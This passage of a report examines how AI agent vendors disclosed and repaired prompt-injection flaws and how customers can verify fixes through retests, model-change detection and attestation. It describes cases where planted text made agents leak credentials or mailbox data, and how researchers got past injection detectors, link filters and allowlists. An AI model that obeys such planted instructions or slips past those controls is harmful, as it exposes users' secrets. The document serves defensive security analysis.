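| Repair | Blocked one command, changed the documentation | Added instructions to the system prompt | None specified |

The vendors' replies, as Guan quotes them, are hard to reconcile with how seriously the vendors took the reports. Anthropic rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10, but said the product "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". GitHub first closed the report, saying that the issue was known, that it couldn't reproduce it and that it posed no significant risk. Guan then showed from the product's own code that GitHub had built a defence against this very problem. GitHub reopened the report and paid, but called the problem a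 previously identified architectural limitation that it was exploring ways to restrict.

None of these repairs closed the attack route. In SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Guan points out that Google's new instructions left the agent with the same tools as before. Guan thinks the attack on Anthropic's product would still work in principle with different text, but hadn't attempted a full bypass of the fix. Guan recommends listing the few tools and secrets an agent needs and withholding everything else, because a list of forbidden commands will always miss some.

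Some support for this came two weeks later, on 29 April, when Microsoft's threat researchers told Anthropic that a different tool could read credentials in a related product, Claude Code's GitHub Action. Anthropic had isolated the tool that runs commands, but not the one that reads files. It released a fix on 5 May that blocked access to certain sensitive files. This was a different product, so Microsoft hadn't bypassed the repair that Guan's report led to, but the underlying problem was the same. The agent could still reach the credentials, and Anthropic was blocking ways to read them one at a time.

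### Whether advisories followed

The Next Web reported in April that none of the three companies had assigned a CVE identifier or published an advisory. Anthropic had added to the security section of its documentation, but maintainers who had installed the product months earlier had no particular reason to reread it. Anyone who had pinned an older version could stay exposed without knowing it.

Google did publish an advisory for the same product nine days after Guan's post. OSV's *Gemini CLI* (2026) dates it to 24 April and gives it the maximum severity of 10.0. The CVE record, Google Cloud's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), followed on 24 June. Both credit researchers other than Guan and describe different flaws, though the advisory also covers text from strangers that leads the agent to run commands. A project that followed the advisory's guidance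 on restricting tools would probably have reduced its exposure to Guan's attack.

Anthropic has since assigned an identifier, CVE-2026-54316, to a different flaw in Claude Code. It did so only after issuing several patches, according to Underhill (2026) in *Black Hat 2026*. None of the three companies seems to have published an advisory or assigned an identifier for Guan's findings by early December 2026.

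### EchoLeak and its CVE record

Microsoft handled EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot described earlier, more openly. The security firm Aim Security reported it in January 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft tried a fix in April, then found further problems in May. The whole process took five months, which Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss called very long for such a flaw. He explained that Microsoft had needed time to find the right teams and teach them about a new kind of problem. Aim held back its research until the repair was complete.

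Part of the delay came from trying to block the attack's paths one by one. According to TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*, those early efforts failed because AI is unpredictable and there were so many places an attack could go. Copilot already had several such defences. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack got past a detector for planted instructions, a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a list of approved sites from which the answer could load images. They think strictly separating outsiders' emails from internal documents could have blocked the attack, but they didn't test any repair.

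The list of approved sites failed because one of them, a Microsoft service, would forward a request to any address the attacker chose. Similarly, the firewall for GitHub's Copilot Agent allowed traffic to GitHub itself, where an attacker could collect the stolen credentials. Vulners' *CVE-2026-54316 Claude Code* describes a third example, in which Claude Code could open any page on Hugging Face's website without asking, including pages that an attacker controlled. A vendor that restricts where an agent can send data should therefore check what outsiders can do at each permitted destination, even if the list is short.

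Microsoft completed the repair on its own servers in May and published an advisory with a CVE identifier on 11 June. exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the advisory, in which Microsoft tells customers that it has fully mitigated the flaw, that they don't need to do anything, and that the identifier is for transparency. The entry also records no known exploitation.

Customers learned about the flaw but not much about the repair. The public record, as GCVE displays it, has a dash in place of the affected version. A customer can't tell from the advisory when the exposure began, or whether Microsoft closed the route or only made the attack harder. The severity is also unsettled. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high).

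### ShadowLeak and the attack that followed it

OpenAI repaired a similar flaw in 2025, and researchers bypassed the repair within weeks. The security firm Radware had found that a hidden instruction in an email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research feature send out data from the user's Gmail inbox, an attack it called ShadowLeak. Radware's Zvika Babo then reported a successor, ZombieAgent, which could also reach data in Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub.

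| | EchoLeak | ShadowLeak | ZombieAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | January 2025 | 18 June 2025 | September 2025 |
| First fix | April 2025 | Early August 2025 | 16 December 2025 |
| Later fix | May 2025 | See ZombieAgent | None reported |
| Public | 11 June 2025 | September 2025 | 8 January 2026 |

The dates when ShadowLeak was reported and fixed are from ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025). The ZombieAgent dates are from Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, except the exact day of the fix, which is from BeyondMachines' *ZombieAgent attack techniques exploit ChatGPT connectors to steal data*.

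OpenAI's existing protection stopped ChatGPT from adding data to a web address before opening it. eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* explains that Babo found a way to leak data without altering any address. The protection worked as designed, but ChatGPT could still read private mail, take instructions from a stranger's message and contact an outside server. Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions* reports that after the second report, OpenAI restricted the agent from opening links from emails, with some exceptions. This is closer to removing a permission, so it should hold up better, although the exceptions need the same scrutiny as any list of approved sites.

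A customer who heard in September that OpenAI had fixed ShadowLeak could reasonably have reconnected Gmail, about three months before the second fix. An honest notice would have said that OpenAI had blocked one way of sending data out and that others might exist.

### Who stays exposed after a fix

A repair on the vendor's servers protects every customer at once, but it can't recover data that has already leaked, and customers can't see for themselves what changed.

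More customers remain exposed after a vendor fixes installed software. According to Google's advisory, which Corgea's *Gemini CLI* reproduces in full, the GitHub integration runs the newest version of Gemini CLI by default, so most projects received the new code automatically. Projects set to use a specific version had to upgrade themselves. Google also asked everyone who used the integration to review their settings, because the update stopped the agent from automatically trusting the folder it worked in, and some automated jobs would no longer load their configuration. A maintainer could get such a job running again by declaring the folder trusted, without following Google's advice on handling text from strangers, but the project would then keep much of the old risk despite running the patched version.

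An update also removes only the flaws that the vendor knew about. In February 2026, Tenable (2026) reported a flaw in Claude Code's GitHub Action that Anthropic fixed in version 1.0.78. RyotaK of GMO Flatt Security had reported a separate flaw in January. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic's own Claude Code action* reports that Anthropic fixed the core problem within four days but kept strengthening the product through the spring, and that version 1.0.94 contains the patches. A project that updated only to 1.0.78 after reading Tenable's notice would have missed some of that work.

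Fixing one flaw in the lamp shop's hosted agent could require a server-side repair to the harness, an update to a connector that the shop runs itself, and a narrower permission on the order database. The vendor has to tell customers which of these changes it has made for them.

### What an agent advisory should state

A list of affected and fixed versions, the core of an ordinary advisory, isn't enough for an agent. The lamp shop's vendor could publish something like this:

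| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Affected versions and settings | All hosted agents with outgoing mail on and approval off. Mail connector before version 3.2. |
| Dates of exposure | 3 March, when we changed models, to 21 May |
| Kind of repair | Our servers now block any email that contains order details unless it goes to the address on that order. We have not changed the model. |
| Remaining risk | Planted text can still influence the agent, including when it changes order records. |
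| Signs of past misuse | We searched our logs from 1 April and found two suspicious emails. We have told both customers. We no longer have the March logs. |
| Customer action | Update the connector. Limit order lookup to recent orders. Check mail sent in March. |

Settings can change how serious a flaw is. Constantin reports that the security firm Manifold rated its attack on Claude for Chrome high severity under default settings, but critical for users who had turned on a mode that lets the assistant act without asking. An advisory with a single score would have misled one of these groups.

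A vendor of a hosted agent should tell customers the dates when a flaw was present, as a vendor of installed software would list the affected versions. Customers can check what the agent did in April, even though they can't look up which version was running then. The start date is often harder to establish than the end date, since the flaw may have arrived with a new model or connector. A vendor that isn't sure when the flaw began should give the earliest plausible date.

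Vendors are most likely to leave the kind of repair and the remaining risk out of a notice, because it's awkward to announce a fix and admit its limits together. Customers who read only "fixed" may switch off their own approval step, which they would know to keep if the notice said the vendor had added a filter. The vendor can describe the repair in a sentence without explaining how to bypass it.

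The vendor may be the only one able to look for past misuse. ZombieAgent sent data out from OpenAI's servers, and SecurityBrief reports Radware's warning that a customer's own monitoring might not detect it. The vendor should say which records it searched and how far back they go, because a company that didn't look could also truthfully say "we have no evidence of exploitation". Past misuse is a practical concern for agents on GitHub. Microsoft began its research after seeing attempts at prompt injection in public repositories that used several vendors' agents.

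Customers may need to clean up after a repair. If someone had stolen a project's API key through Claude Code Security Review in October 2025, blocking a command in November would not have cancelled the key. The project would have needed to replace it and search old job logs for signs of the theft. In a post reproduced by ThreatCluster, Guan suggests that projects also check for hidden text in requests they had already given to Copilot. The vendors should have given users this advice themselves, months earlier.

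### Vendors' reasons for publishing less

Vendors have traditionally kept quiet about flaws in hosted services because customers have nothing to install. This reasoning was once close to official policy. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) cites a 2019 CVE Program rule that allowed identifiers for cloud flaws that needed action from customers or peers. Microsoft changed its practice in *Toward greater transparency* (2024), promising identifiers for critical cloud flaws whether or not customers had to act. Under the revised CVE rules, numbering authorities should disclose a flaw that could cause significant harm, even when nobody else has to act on it. Even with nothing to install, customers may need to investigate a possible leak, tell the people affected, or decide whether to leave the agent connected.

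Another objection is that more advisories create more noise, which vendors can address better by labelling advisories clearly than by withholding them. Microsoft accepted that some customers wouldn't want to spend time on flaws that required no action from them, so it added a column to its security guide that lets customers filter these out. It still publishes advisories for these flaws, including *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) in June.

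Anthropic's and GitHub's replies to Guan suggest a different reason, that a known limitation isn't a new vulnerability. Vendors disagree about what counts as a vulnerability, and a separate advisory for every successful prompt injection wouldn't help anyone. But if a product isn't designed to withstand prompt injection, few things are more important for people who run it on strangers' text to know. A vendor can publish one standing notice of the limitation, then an advisory whenever it changes a control or learns that a particular setting exposes credentials. GitHub's position is weaker than Anthropic's because GitHub had built defences against credential theft and Guan had shown that they failed.

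Vendors also worry that their notices will help attackers. A Data Center Knowledge headline sums up Microsoft's case for short notices as "We Don't Want to Zero-Day Our Customers". A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before a fix exists. This concern is serious when customers still have to install an update, because even a vague description can be enough for an attacker's agent to find the flaw. It is much weaker once the vendor of a hosted service has blocked the attack for all customers. If the repair only makes the attack less likely to succeed, the vendor can leave out the attack text and still name the affected settings and the control to apply. The same article reports complaints that Microsoft's notices said too little for customers to decide what to fix first.

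Vendors can disclose flaws in agents through the existing framework, although The Next Web suggests that they lack an established one. The framework is awkward for agents, as the dash in EchoLeak's version field shows, but Microsoft and Google have both published CVE records for flaws in their agents, and Anthropic has assigned an identifier for one of its own. Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models find in other people's software, which included 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories by 2 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Unfamiliarity with the process therefore can't explain why the flaw Guan reported has neither a CVE record nor an advisory.

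## How customers can check that a fix was applied

The lamp shop's vendor announces that its servers now block any email containing order details unless it goes to the address on that order. The shop hasn't installed anything and can't see the vendor's servers, so at first it has only the announcement to rely on. That may be enough for a minor flaw, but this one leaked customers' data, and researchers have bypassed announced fixes to agents before. The shop can look for better evidence, listed here roughly in order of strength.

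| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's statement | What the vendor claims | Whether the claim is true |
| Advisory naming versions | Which versions the vendor considers fixed | Which version is handling the customer's requests |
| Pinned versions and a change log | Which version the customer should be getting, and what has changed | Changes the vendor didn't log |
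| Machine-readable status file | The vendor's verdict on each product, in a form that scanners can read | Whether the verdict is right |
| Customer's retest | How this agent responded to these attacks on these days | Other attacks and later versions |
| Outside tester's retest | The same, usually with better attacks and a comparison with the old version | Whether the customer's own settings change the result |
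| Signed build with attestation or a public log | Which software is running | Whether that software resists the attack |

The order is least clear at the bottom of the table, because a retest shows only how the agent behaves and attestation shows only what is running. A customer with a lot at stake would want both.

### Statements, versions and change logs

A vendor's statement is more useful if customers can test it. If the vendor describes the block on outgoing mail, an employee of the shop can ask the agent to send an invented customer's order details to another address and see whether they arrive. The shop has no specific claim to test if the vendor says only "We have fixed the issue."

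An advisory that names fixed versions works well for software the shop runs itself, such as the mail connector, because the shop can look up the installed version. For a hosted agent, the vendor has to supply the version number, preferably in the log entry for each action. The shop could then see which version handled a particular email, although it would still rely on the vendor to report the number correctly.

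Pinning means requesting an exact version instead of the newest one. Many model developers offer dated versions, and an agent vendor can number its own releases. That number should change whenever the vendor changes the model, the standing instructions, the harness, a connector or a default permission, and a change log should explain each new number. The shop can then tell whether the agent it tested in May is still the one answering email in July.

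A pinned version also keeps its flaws, so the vendor must tell customers when to move to a newer one. ASD's ACSC recommends being able to return an agent to an earlier version if it starts behaving unpredictably. Doing so can bring a flaw back, so the change log should include any such reversal. The agency also recommends keeping an approved list of tools and their versions. If the shop removes the vulnerable connector from that list, nobody can reinstall it by accident.

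A model's public name often doesn't identify one fixed system. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable. OpenAI reversed the update within four days but called the model GPT-4o throughout, so users couldn't tell which version they had.

Dated versions are better, but customers can't easily confirm that they stay the same. OpenAI used to return a "system fingerprint" with each reply, a code meant to identify the configuration that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt with the same settings each time and collected 69,600 of these codes over two months in 2026. The four dated versions they tested returned between 37 and 163 different codes each, and no code accounted for more than 19% of any version's replies.

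The code also depends on servers and software, so this doesn't show that OpenAI kept changing the models. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) monitored 19 OpenAI endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a model) in 2025 and detected no changes. The two studies cover different periods, but together they suggest that a customer who retested after every new code would mostly be reacting to routine server changes. OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer interface.

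### Status files that scanners can read

A company with hundreds of products can't read every advisory, so the software industry has developed files that scanners can process. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a product. The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) is a standard format for advisories. A Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) file gives a product's status for a particular vulnerability as affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation.

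A scanner can combine these files. If the SBOM for the shop's agent lists version 3.1 of the mail connector, and a CSAF advisory covers every version before 3.2, the scanner flags the agent. The vendor can then publish a VEX file that marks the next release as fixed. If the vendor marks a product as not affected, it should give a reason, such as that the vulnerable code never runs. ASD's ACSC advises buyers of agents to use CISA's guidance on SBOMs. An agent's SBOM should also include the dated model version and every connector, since a scanner can't match a component that isn't listed.

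These files make the vendor's claims easier to process but no more reliable. For example, the entry for DeepSeek in the jailbreak disclosure was machine-readable but contradictory. The four statuses also fit model-level flaws badly. If the vendor has added a filter that stops nine attacks in ten, "fixed" is misleading. "Affected" is more accurate, with a note recommending that customers keep their approval step on.

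### Retesting the outbound-mail route

Suppose the original report said that planted text made the agent email another customer's order details to a stranger in about 5% of attempts. To retest this attack, the shop needs a test copy of the agent, two invented customers, and an outside mailbox to use as the stranger's address. It should switch off its own approval step in the copy, because if an employee blocks every email, the shop can't tell whether the vendor's fix works. It should also clear the copy's memory before each trial so that one attack can't affect the next.

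After each trial, the shop checks the outside mailbox and the log of tool calls. If the model ignored the planted text every time, the trials never tested the new block. So an employee should also ask the agent directly to send the details to the wrong address, or an engineer at the vendor should send that request straight to the harness. As with other direct tests of the harness, a few requests for each type of email are enough.

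The planted-text attack needs many more trials because it works only some of the time. By the repeated-attempt formula, *n* independent trials all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the success rate. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this falls to 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

If an attack never succeeds in 100 trials, the upper bound on its success rate is about 3%. With 300 trials, the bound is about 1%. The true rate may be zero, but the trials can't show that, and even at a 1% rate an attacker who can send 100 emails will probably succeed at least once.

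Customers also can't tell from clean results whether the vendor closed the route or only added a good filter. If a filter cut the success rate from 5% to 0.5%, 100 trials of the attack would all fail about 61% of the time, and 300 would all fail about 22% of the time. This is another reason to test the block directly.

The upper bound applies only to the attacks the shop tried. The vendor probably used the attack text in the original report to develop the fix, so this text is now the least likely to work. The shop needs to test variants that differ in wording, entry point (an attachment, a supplier's file) and how they present the order details.

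How the shop divides its trials also matters. If it runs 300 trials on 10 wordings, with 30 trials each, the upper bound for any one wording is about 10%, not 1%. If the 10 wordings are a random sample of those an attacker might use, up to about 26% of all such wordings could still work reliably. The shop would learn more about new attacks by trying 300 different wordings once each, and more about one known attack by repeating it.

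The shop should also run the same attacks on the old version as a control. If they fail there too, perhaps because a spam filter removed the test emails before the agent saw them, the retest doesn't show whether the repair worked. If the attack works 5 times in 100 on the old version and never in 100 on the new one, the repair probably helped, because two equally vulnerable versions would produce that split of the five successes only about 3% of the time. With three successes instead of five, the figure would be about 12%, and the shop should run more trials. It should also check that ordinary replies still go out, because an agent that can't send any mail would pass all these tests.

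A retest record should include the number of trials and successes for each variant, the result of the control, the agent's settings, and the model, version and access route, which developers told Longpre and colleagues they need in a flaw report. It should also include an expiry condition, because a new model may respond differently to the same text. The shop therefore can't combine 100 clean trials from before a model update with 200 from after it and claim an upper bound of 1%.

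The shop could reasonably run all 300 trials after each model update, and test the block directly after each change to the harness, mail connector or permissions. Because some changes go unannounced, it could also run about 60 trials a month, which would very probably catch the original attack if it returned with a 5% success rate. If an attack succeeds even once, the route is open again, and the shop should turn its approval step back on before investigating.

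### Detecting that a hosted model has changed

This schedule works only if someone knows when the model changes. An agent vendor that rents its model may not know either. Researchers have developed inexpensive tests for whether a model has changed since the last check and whether it is the one the provider claims.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues detect changes to a model using log probabilities, which measure how likely the model is to produce each possible next token. They sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for over four months and compared the log probabilities for the first token of each reply. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights anyone can download. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. The method's main weakness is that only 23% of the endpoints they could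 reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, return log probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the model's text output. The researchers look for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost tied. At the lowest randomness setting, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts it switches between the two. Even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie, so that only one of the two tokens still appears. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found 8 lasting changes. A public change log confirmed one of them, in which the provider Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one.

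*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) tests whether a model is the one claimed by collecting many one-word answers to trivial questions and comparing them with answers from a trusted copy of the model. This can work because models are bad at choosing random numbers, and each has its own bias. When asked 30 times for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. The test excludes models that always reason before answering, which may include some of the newest.

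*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses a harder case, in which a provider sends only some requests to a different model. It measures how surprising each reply would be if the claimed model had written it, then counts the outliers. This requires the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as Claude or GPT.

The table gives each method's accuracy and cost. AUC is the probability that a method gives a changed model a more suspicious score than an unchanged one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The equal error rate is a test's error rate when it wrongly rejects genuine models at the same rate as it wrongly accepts others.

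| Method | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | AUC 0.915 | $0.14 a year for hourly checks |
| Near-tied prompts | AUC 0.9 | $2.20 a year for hourly checks |
| One-word answers | Equal error rate of 9.5% | 240 queries, a few cents at most |
| API-TAIL | False alarms up to 6.9%. Caught a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. | 200 requests, under $0.16, plus computing time |

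The tests are cheap, but many of their alarms may be false. If one endpoint in 20 served the wrong model, a test with a 9.5% error rate would raise about two false alarms for every real one. An alarm therefore justifies asking the provider about it or retesting, but not accusing anyone of fraud. A real difference may also have an innocent explanation. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists smaller, fine-tuned, unrelated and quantised models as possible substitutes. Quantised versions store the model's numbers less precisely to save money, and a provider may consider them to be the same model.

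API-TAIL's three weak results all involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the model under test, and in one of them the method never detected the substitution. A customer checking whether some requests still reach the old, vulnerable model has to detect the same kind of substitution. Successive releases can be so similar that testing for the flaw itself is more informative than testing for the model's identity.

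Most customers of an agent can't run these tests themselves. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that users of hosted services typically see only a fixed interface and can't control how the model samples its replies. The shop could email its agent and ask for a random number, but the answer would also depend on the vendor's standing instructions. The agent vendor has direct access to the model, so it should run the tests and report any alarm to its customers.

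The tests also can't detect a fix made outside the model. The vendor's block on outgoing mail is in the harness, so it wouldn't change the model's answers. But if the vendor claims it switched to a retrained model in May, and a sensitive test found no change that month, the shop has good reason to ask for an explanation.

### Signed builds, attestation and public logs

A vendor can sign a build, which is a finished copy of its software, with a secret key so that anyone can check that the file came from the vendor and that nobody has altered it. This is enough for the connector the shop runs itself. For software on the vendor's servers, the shop needs remote attestation, which uses the server's hardware to show what is running.

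The software runs in a protected area of the processor that even the server's operator can't normally read or change. As *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) explains, the hardware produces cryptographic digests of the initial software and configuration, called "measurements", and signs them with a key rooted in the hardware. The shop's software checks the signature and compares the digests with those published for the repaired build. If the vendor were still running the old build, the digests wouldn't match.

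A transparency log makes it harder for a vendor to show different customers different things. The log is a public list that the vendor can add to but can't secretly edit. The vendor records the digest of each build in the log before using it, and the shop's software refuses to send data to a build that isn't listed. The vendor could still run a flawed build, but doing so would leave a permanent record for others to examine. The protection depends on the vendor recording every relevant change in the same log that customers read.

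Attestation has other limits for an agent. A digest identifies a build but doesn't show that the build is safe. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* notes that protected hardware doesn't itself restrict what the software sends over the network, which is how this flaw leaked data. The shop also has to trust the chip maker. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the evidence is only as reliable as the hardware's design and the list of approved digests, which has to be up to date.

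The digest also has to cover the right parts of the system. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes attesting the filters, sampling settings and serving code as well as the model's weights, with a signed log of changes. For the shop's agent, the harness and its rules matter most, because they contain the fix. If another company runs the model, that company has to provide its own attestation, or the shop's proof won't cover the model.

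Customers can't set up these checks without the provider's cooperation. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies of hosted models and found ten cryptographic or hardware methods for protecting customers against the provider, all of which require that cooperation. Speed is no longer much of a reason to refuse, since protected mode on NVIDIA's Hopper chips adds less than 7% overhead to most queries. Apple already uses attestation and published software images in its Private Cloud Compute service. But Ristea and Mavroudis think that using attestation for AI models at commercial scale would take significant engineering, including key-management systems that don't yet exist.

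*IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a lighter arrangement. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model and keeps about 1 KB of data for each token, so that someone can later audit randomly chosen requests without seeing the model. The audit would show whether the provider used the promised model but, again, not whether that model resists an attack.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) comes closest to combining attestation with a retest. In its design, protected hardware runs a set of tests on a model, then publishes a signed statement that ties the result to digests of the model, the test code and the test data. A vendor could use the same design to show that the build now answering customers' email is the one that passed 300 attacks, without revealing the model or the attack text. The design is for safety benchmarks, so someone would have to extend it to cover an agent's harness and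 tools.

### When the customer can't run the test

The shop may not be allowed to run a retest. When it attacks its own agent, it also attacks the systems of the vendor, the model developer and perhaps a connector supplier, any of whose terms may forbid this. The vendor can solve much of the problem by giving customers written permission to retest published flaws on test accounts, up to a set number of attempts. It would need to get the same permission from its own suppliers.

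The shop also needs the attack text. If the vendor sends it to 500 customers, it will probably leak, and anyone could then use it against customers whose connector is out of date.

A test tenant avoids both problems. It is a separate account on the vendor's servers, with invented customers and a mail tool that delivers only to approved test mailboxes. The shop starts the test, but the vendor doesn't show it the attack text. To make the result harder to fake, the shop can put a random code in an invented order and have the vendor run the attack on the old and new versions of the agent. If the shop's mailbox receives the code from the old version but not the new one, the attack is real, and either the fix works or the vendor didn't run the same attack on the new version. To help tell which, the shop can check the log to see whether the attack text arrived, or have an outsider watch the test.

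The control requires the vendor to keep the old version, which it normally has no reason to do. The vendor could keep the old build in the test tenant, away from real data, for 90 days after the advisory. If the repair is a separate check in the harness, a switch that turns the check off in the test tenant works just as well. Neither option works if the repair was a new model and the developer has withdrawn the old one. The shop would then have to compare its results with the success rate in the original report, which is weaker evidence because other conditions may have changed.

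Retests can also miss a flaw because not every request reaches the same system. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks. Suppose a tenth of the shop's requests still reached an unrepaired version on which the attack works 5% of the time. The attack would then succeed in 0.5% of trials overall, and a retest of 100 trials would probably miss it. If the vendor assigns versions by account or region, the test account might never reach the unrepaired one. The shop should spread its trials over several days and ask the vendor to send test traffic through the same servers as real traffic. A version number in each log entry would help more than extra trials, because the shop could search its logs for the old version.

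A small shop is unlikely to do much of this itself. Customers of the same vendor could instead share an outside tester, paid by the vendor or from a common fund. *You've Changed* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement for detecting model changes, in which community-run observatories sample hosted models and developers share the cost. A shared tester could hold the attack text under a confidentiality agreement, add variants the vendor hasn't seen, and repeat the tests after every model update. Its report to customers would list the versions, the settings, the number of trials and successes, the result of the control, and anything the vendor excluded, but would leave out the attack text.

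The tester's copy of the agent won't match every customer's. If the shop has added a second way to send messages, such as a chat connector, the vendor's block on email may not cover it. To check, the shop can compare its agent's tools and permissions with those in the report, then ask the agent to send an invented customer's details using each tool or permission the report leaves out.

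## Standards, contracts and laws that ask vendors for these practices

Most of the checks a customer can run depend on the vendor's cooperation. Standards recommend parts of that cooperation, but they are voluntary. The relevant laws mostly require vendors to report to governments rather than to customers. A customer with enough bargaining power can write some of the missing requirements into a contract.

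### What the standards ask for

Three texts come closest to covering the whole cycle. One is the six-agency guidance that ASD's ACSC published in May 2026 with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is advice for anyone who builds, sells or runs agents.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is a formal European standard with 13 principles. ETSI is a European standards body, and its standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. To claim that it conforms, a company has to meet the provisions that use "shall", while those that use "should" are recommendations.

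The newest text is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026). ("Super intelligence" has been the US government's term for AI since an executive order of 29 September.) It lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents, and notes that the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

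| | ASD's ACSC and partners | ETSI | NIST, NSA and CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Recommended: "Perform realistic threat modelling" | Vendors "shall analyse threats", and shall repeat the work when a setting changes | No threat model by name. Voluntary: "Identify, map, and restrict" ways an agent could persist or communicate |
| Independent testing | Organisations "should use red teaming". Third-party reviews recommended | Vendors "shall" test before release, and "should use independent security testers" | Voluntary: "Partner with independent external auditors and evaluators" |
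| Disclosure | No disclosure policy. Recommended: share intelligence with trusted partners | Vendors "shall implement and publish" a vulnerability disclosure policy | Voluntary: coordinate with affected parties, notify government, share information publicly |
| Proof of repair | None. Nearest: agents "must prove" that they run unmodified code (recommended) | None. Nearest: vendors "shall" explain security updates to users | None for customers. Nearest: "Verify and strengthen containment" before an agent resumes |

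Independent testing is only a "should" in ETSI's standard, so a vendor can conform without ever hiring an outside tester. To conform, a vendor must have a published way to report flaws, but more than a third of the 264 vendors in the Edinburgh study had no reporting channel at all.

ETSI requires developers who can't resolve a threat to tell the companies that operate the system, which must then tell end users. A vendor whose agent isn't hardened against prompt injection would therefore have to warn its customers, not just admit the problem in a private reply to a researcher.

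ETSI assigns these duties by role, and with agents it can be unclear who has which role. The lamp shop's vendor is a "developer" because it adapts a model into a product, and probably also a "system operator" because it runs that product. The shop might be an operator too, or only an end user, depending on how much of the deployment it is responsible for. ETSI requires operators to test a system before deploying it and to log what it does, while end users have almost no duties, so the shop and the vendor should agree in writing on who is an operator.

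None of the three texts requires a vendor to prove to customers that a repair works. ETSI requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes of any model components they hand over, so recipients can confirm the files are genuine. This doesn't help the customers of a hosted agent, who never receive the files. The attestation that ASD's ACSC recommends would show which code is running, but not whether that code resists an attack. The American practice of verifying containment is the closest to a retest, but the company does it for its own benefit and needn't show anyone the result.

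The six agencies also recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks until security practices mature. An agent that handles customers' addresses and pays refunds arguably already exceeds that limit, so a shop that follows the guidance closely might not buy it.

### NIST's unfinished work on agents

American standards written for agents are at an earlier stage. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which began in February, aims to produce "voluntary guidelines" that will inform industry-led standards. It also covers open protocols for agents and research into how agents prove their identity.

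NIST's control overlays will be more detailed. An overlay is a selection of controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, adapted to one kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a concept paper NIST published in August 2025, proposes five overlays, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. The project page, last updated on 20 October 2026, listed only one overlay text, an annotated outline for predictive AI (systems that forecast or classify).

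A buyer therefore can't yet ask a vendor to comply with NIST's overlay for agents. Even the finished overlay will be voluntary, since NIST tells organisations they may borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as apply to them. In November, NIST (2026) also released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and ways to limit them, open for comment until 18 December. It should give vendors and testers a shared vocabulary, which would be useful because OWASP and MITRE label the same attack so differently.

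### Which legal duties reach agent vendors

Several laws now require companies to report flaws or incidents, but they apply to different companies and different events.

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties from 11 September 2026 | Makers of software and devices sold in the EU | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident affecting the product's security | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 | A national response team and the EU's cyber security agency. The maker must also inform affected users |
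| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California's SB 53, from January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State or other public authorities |
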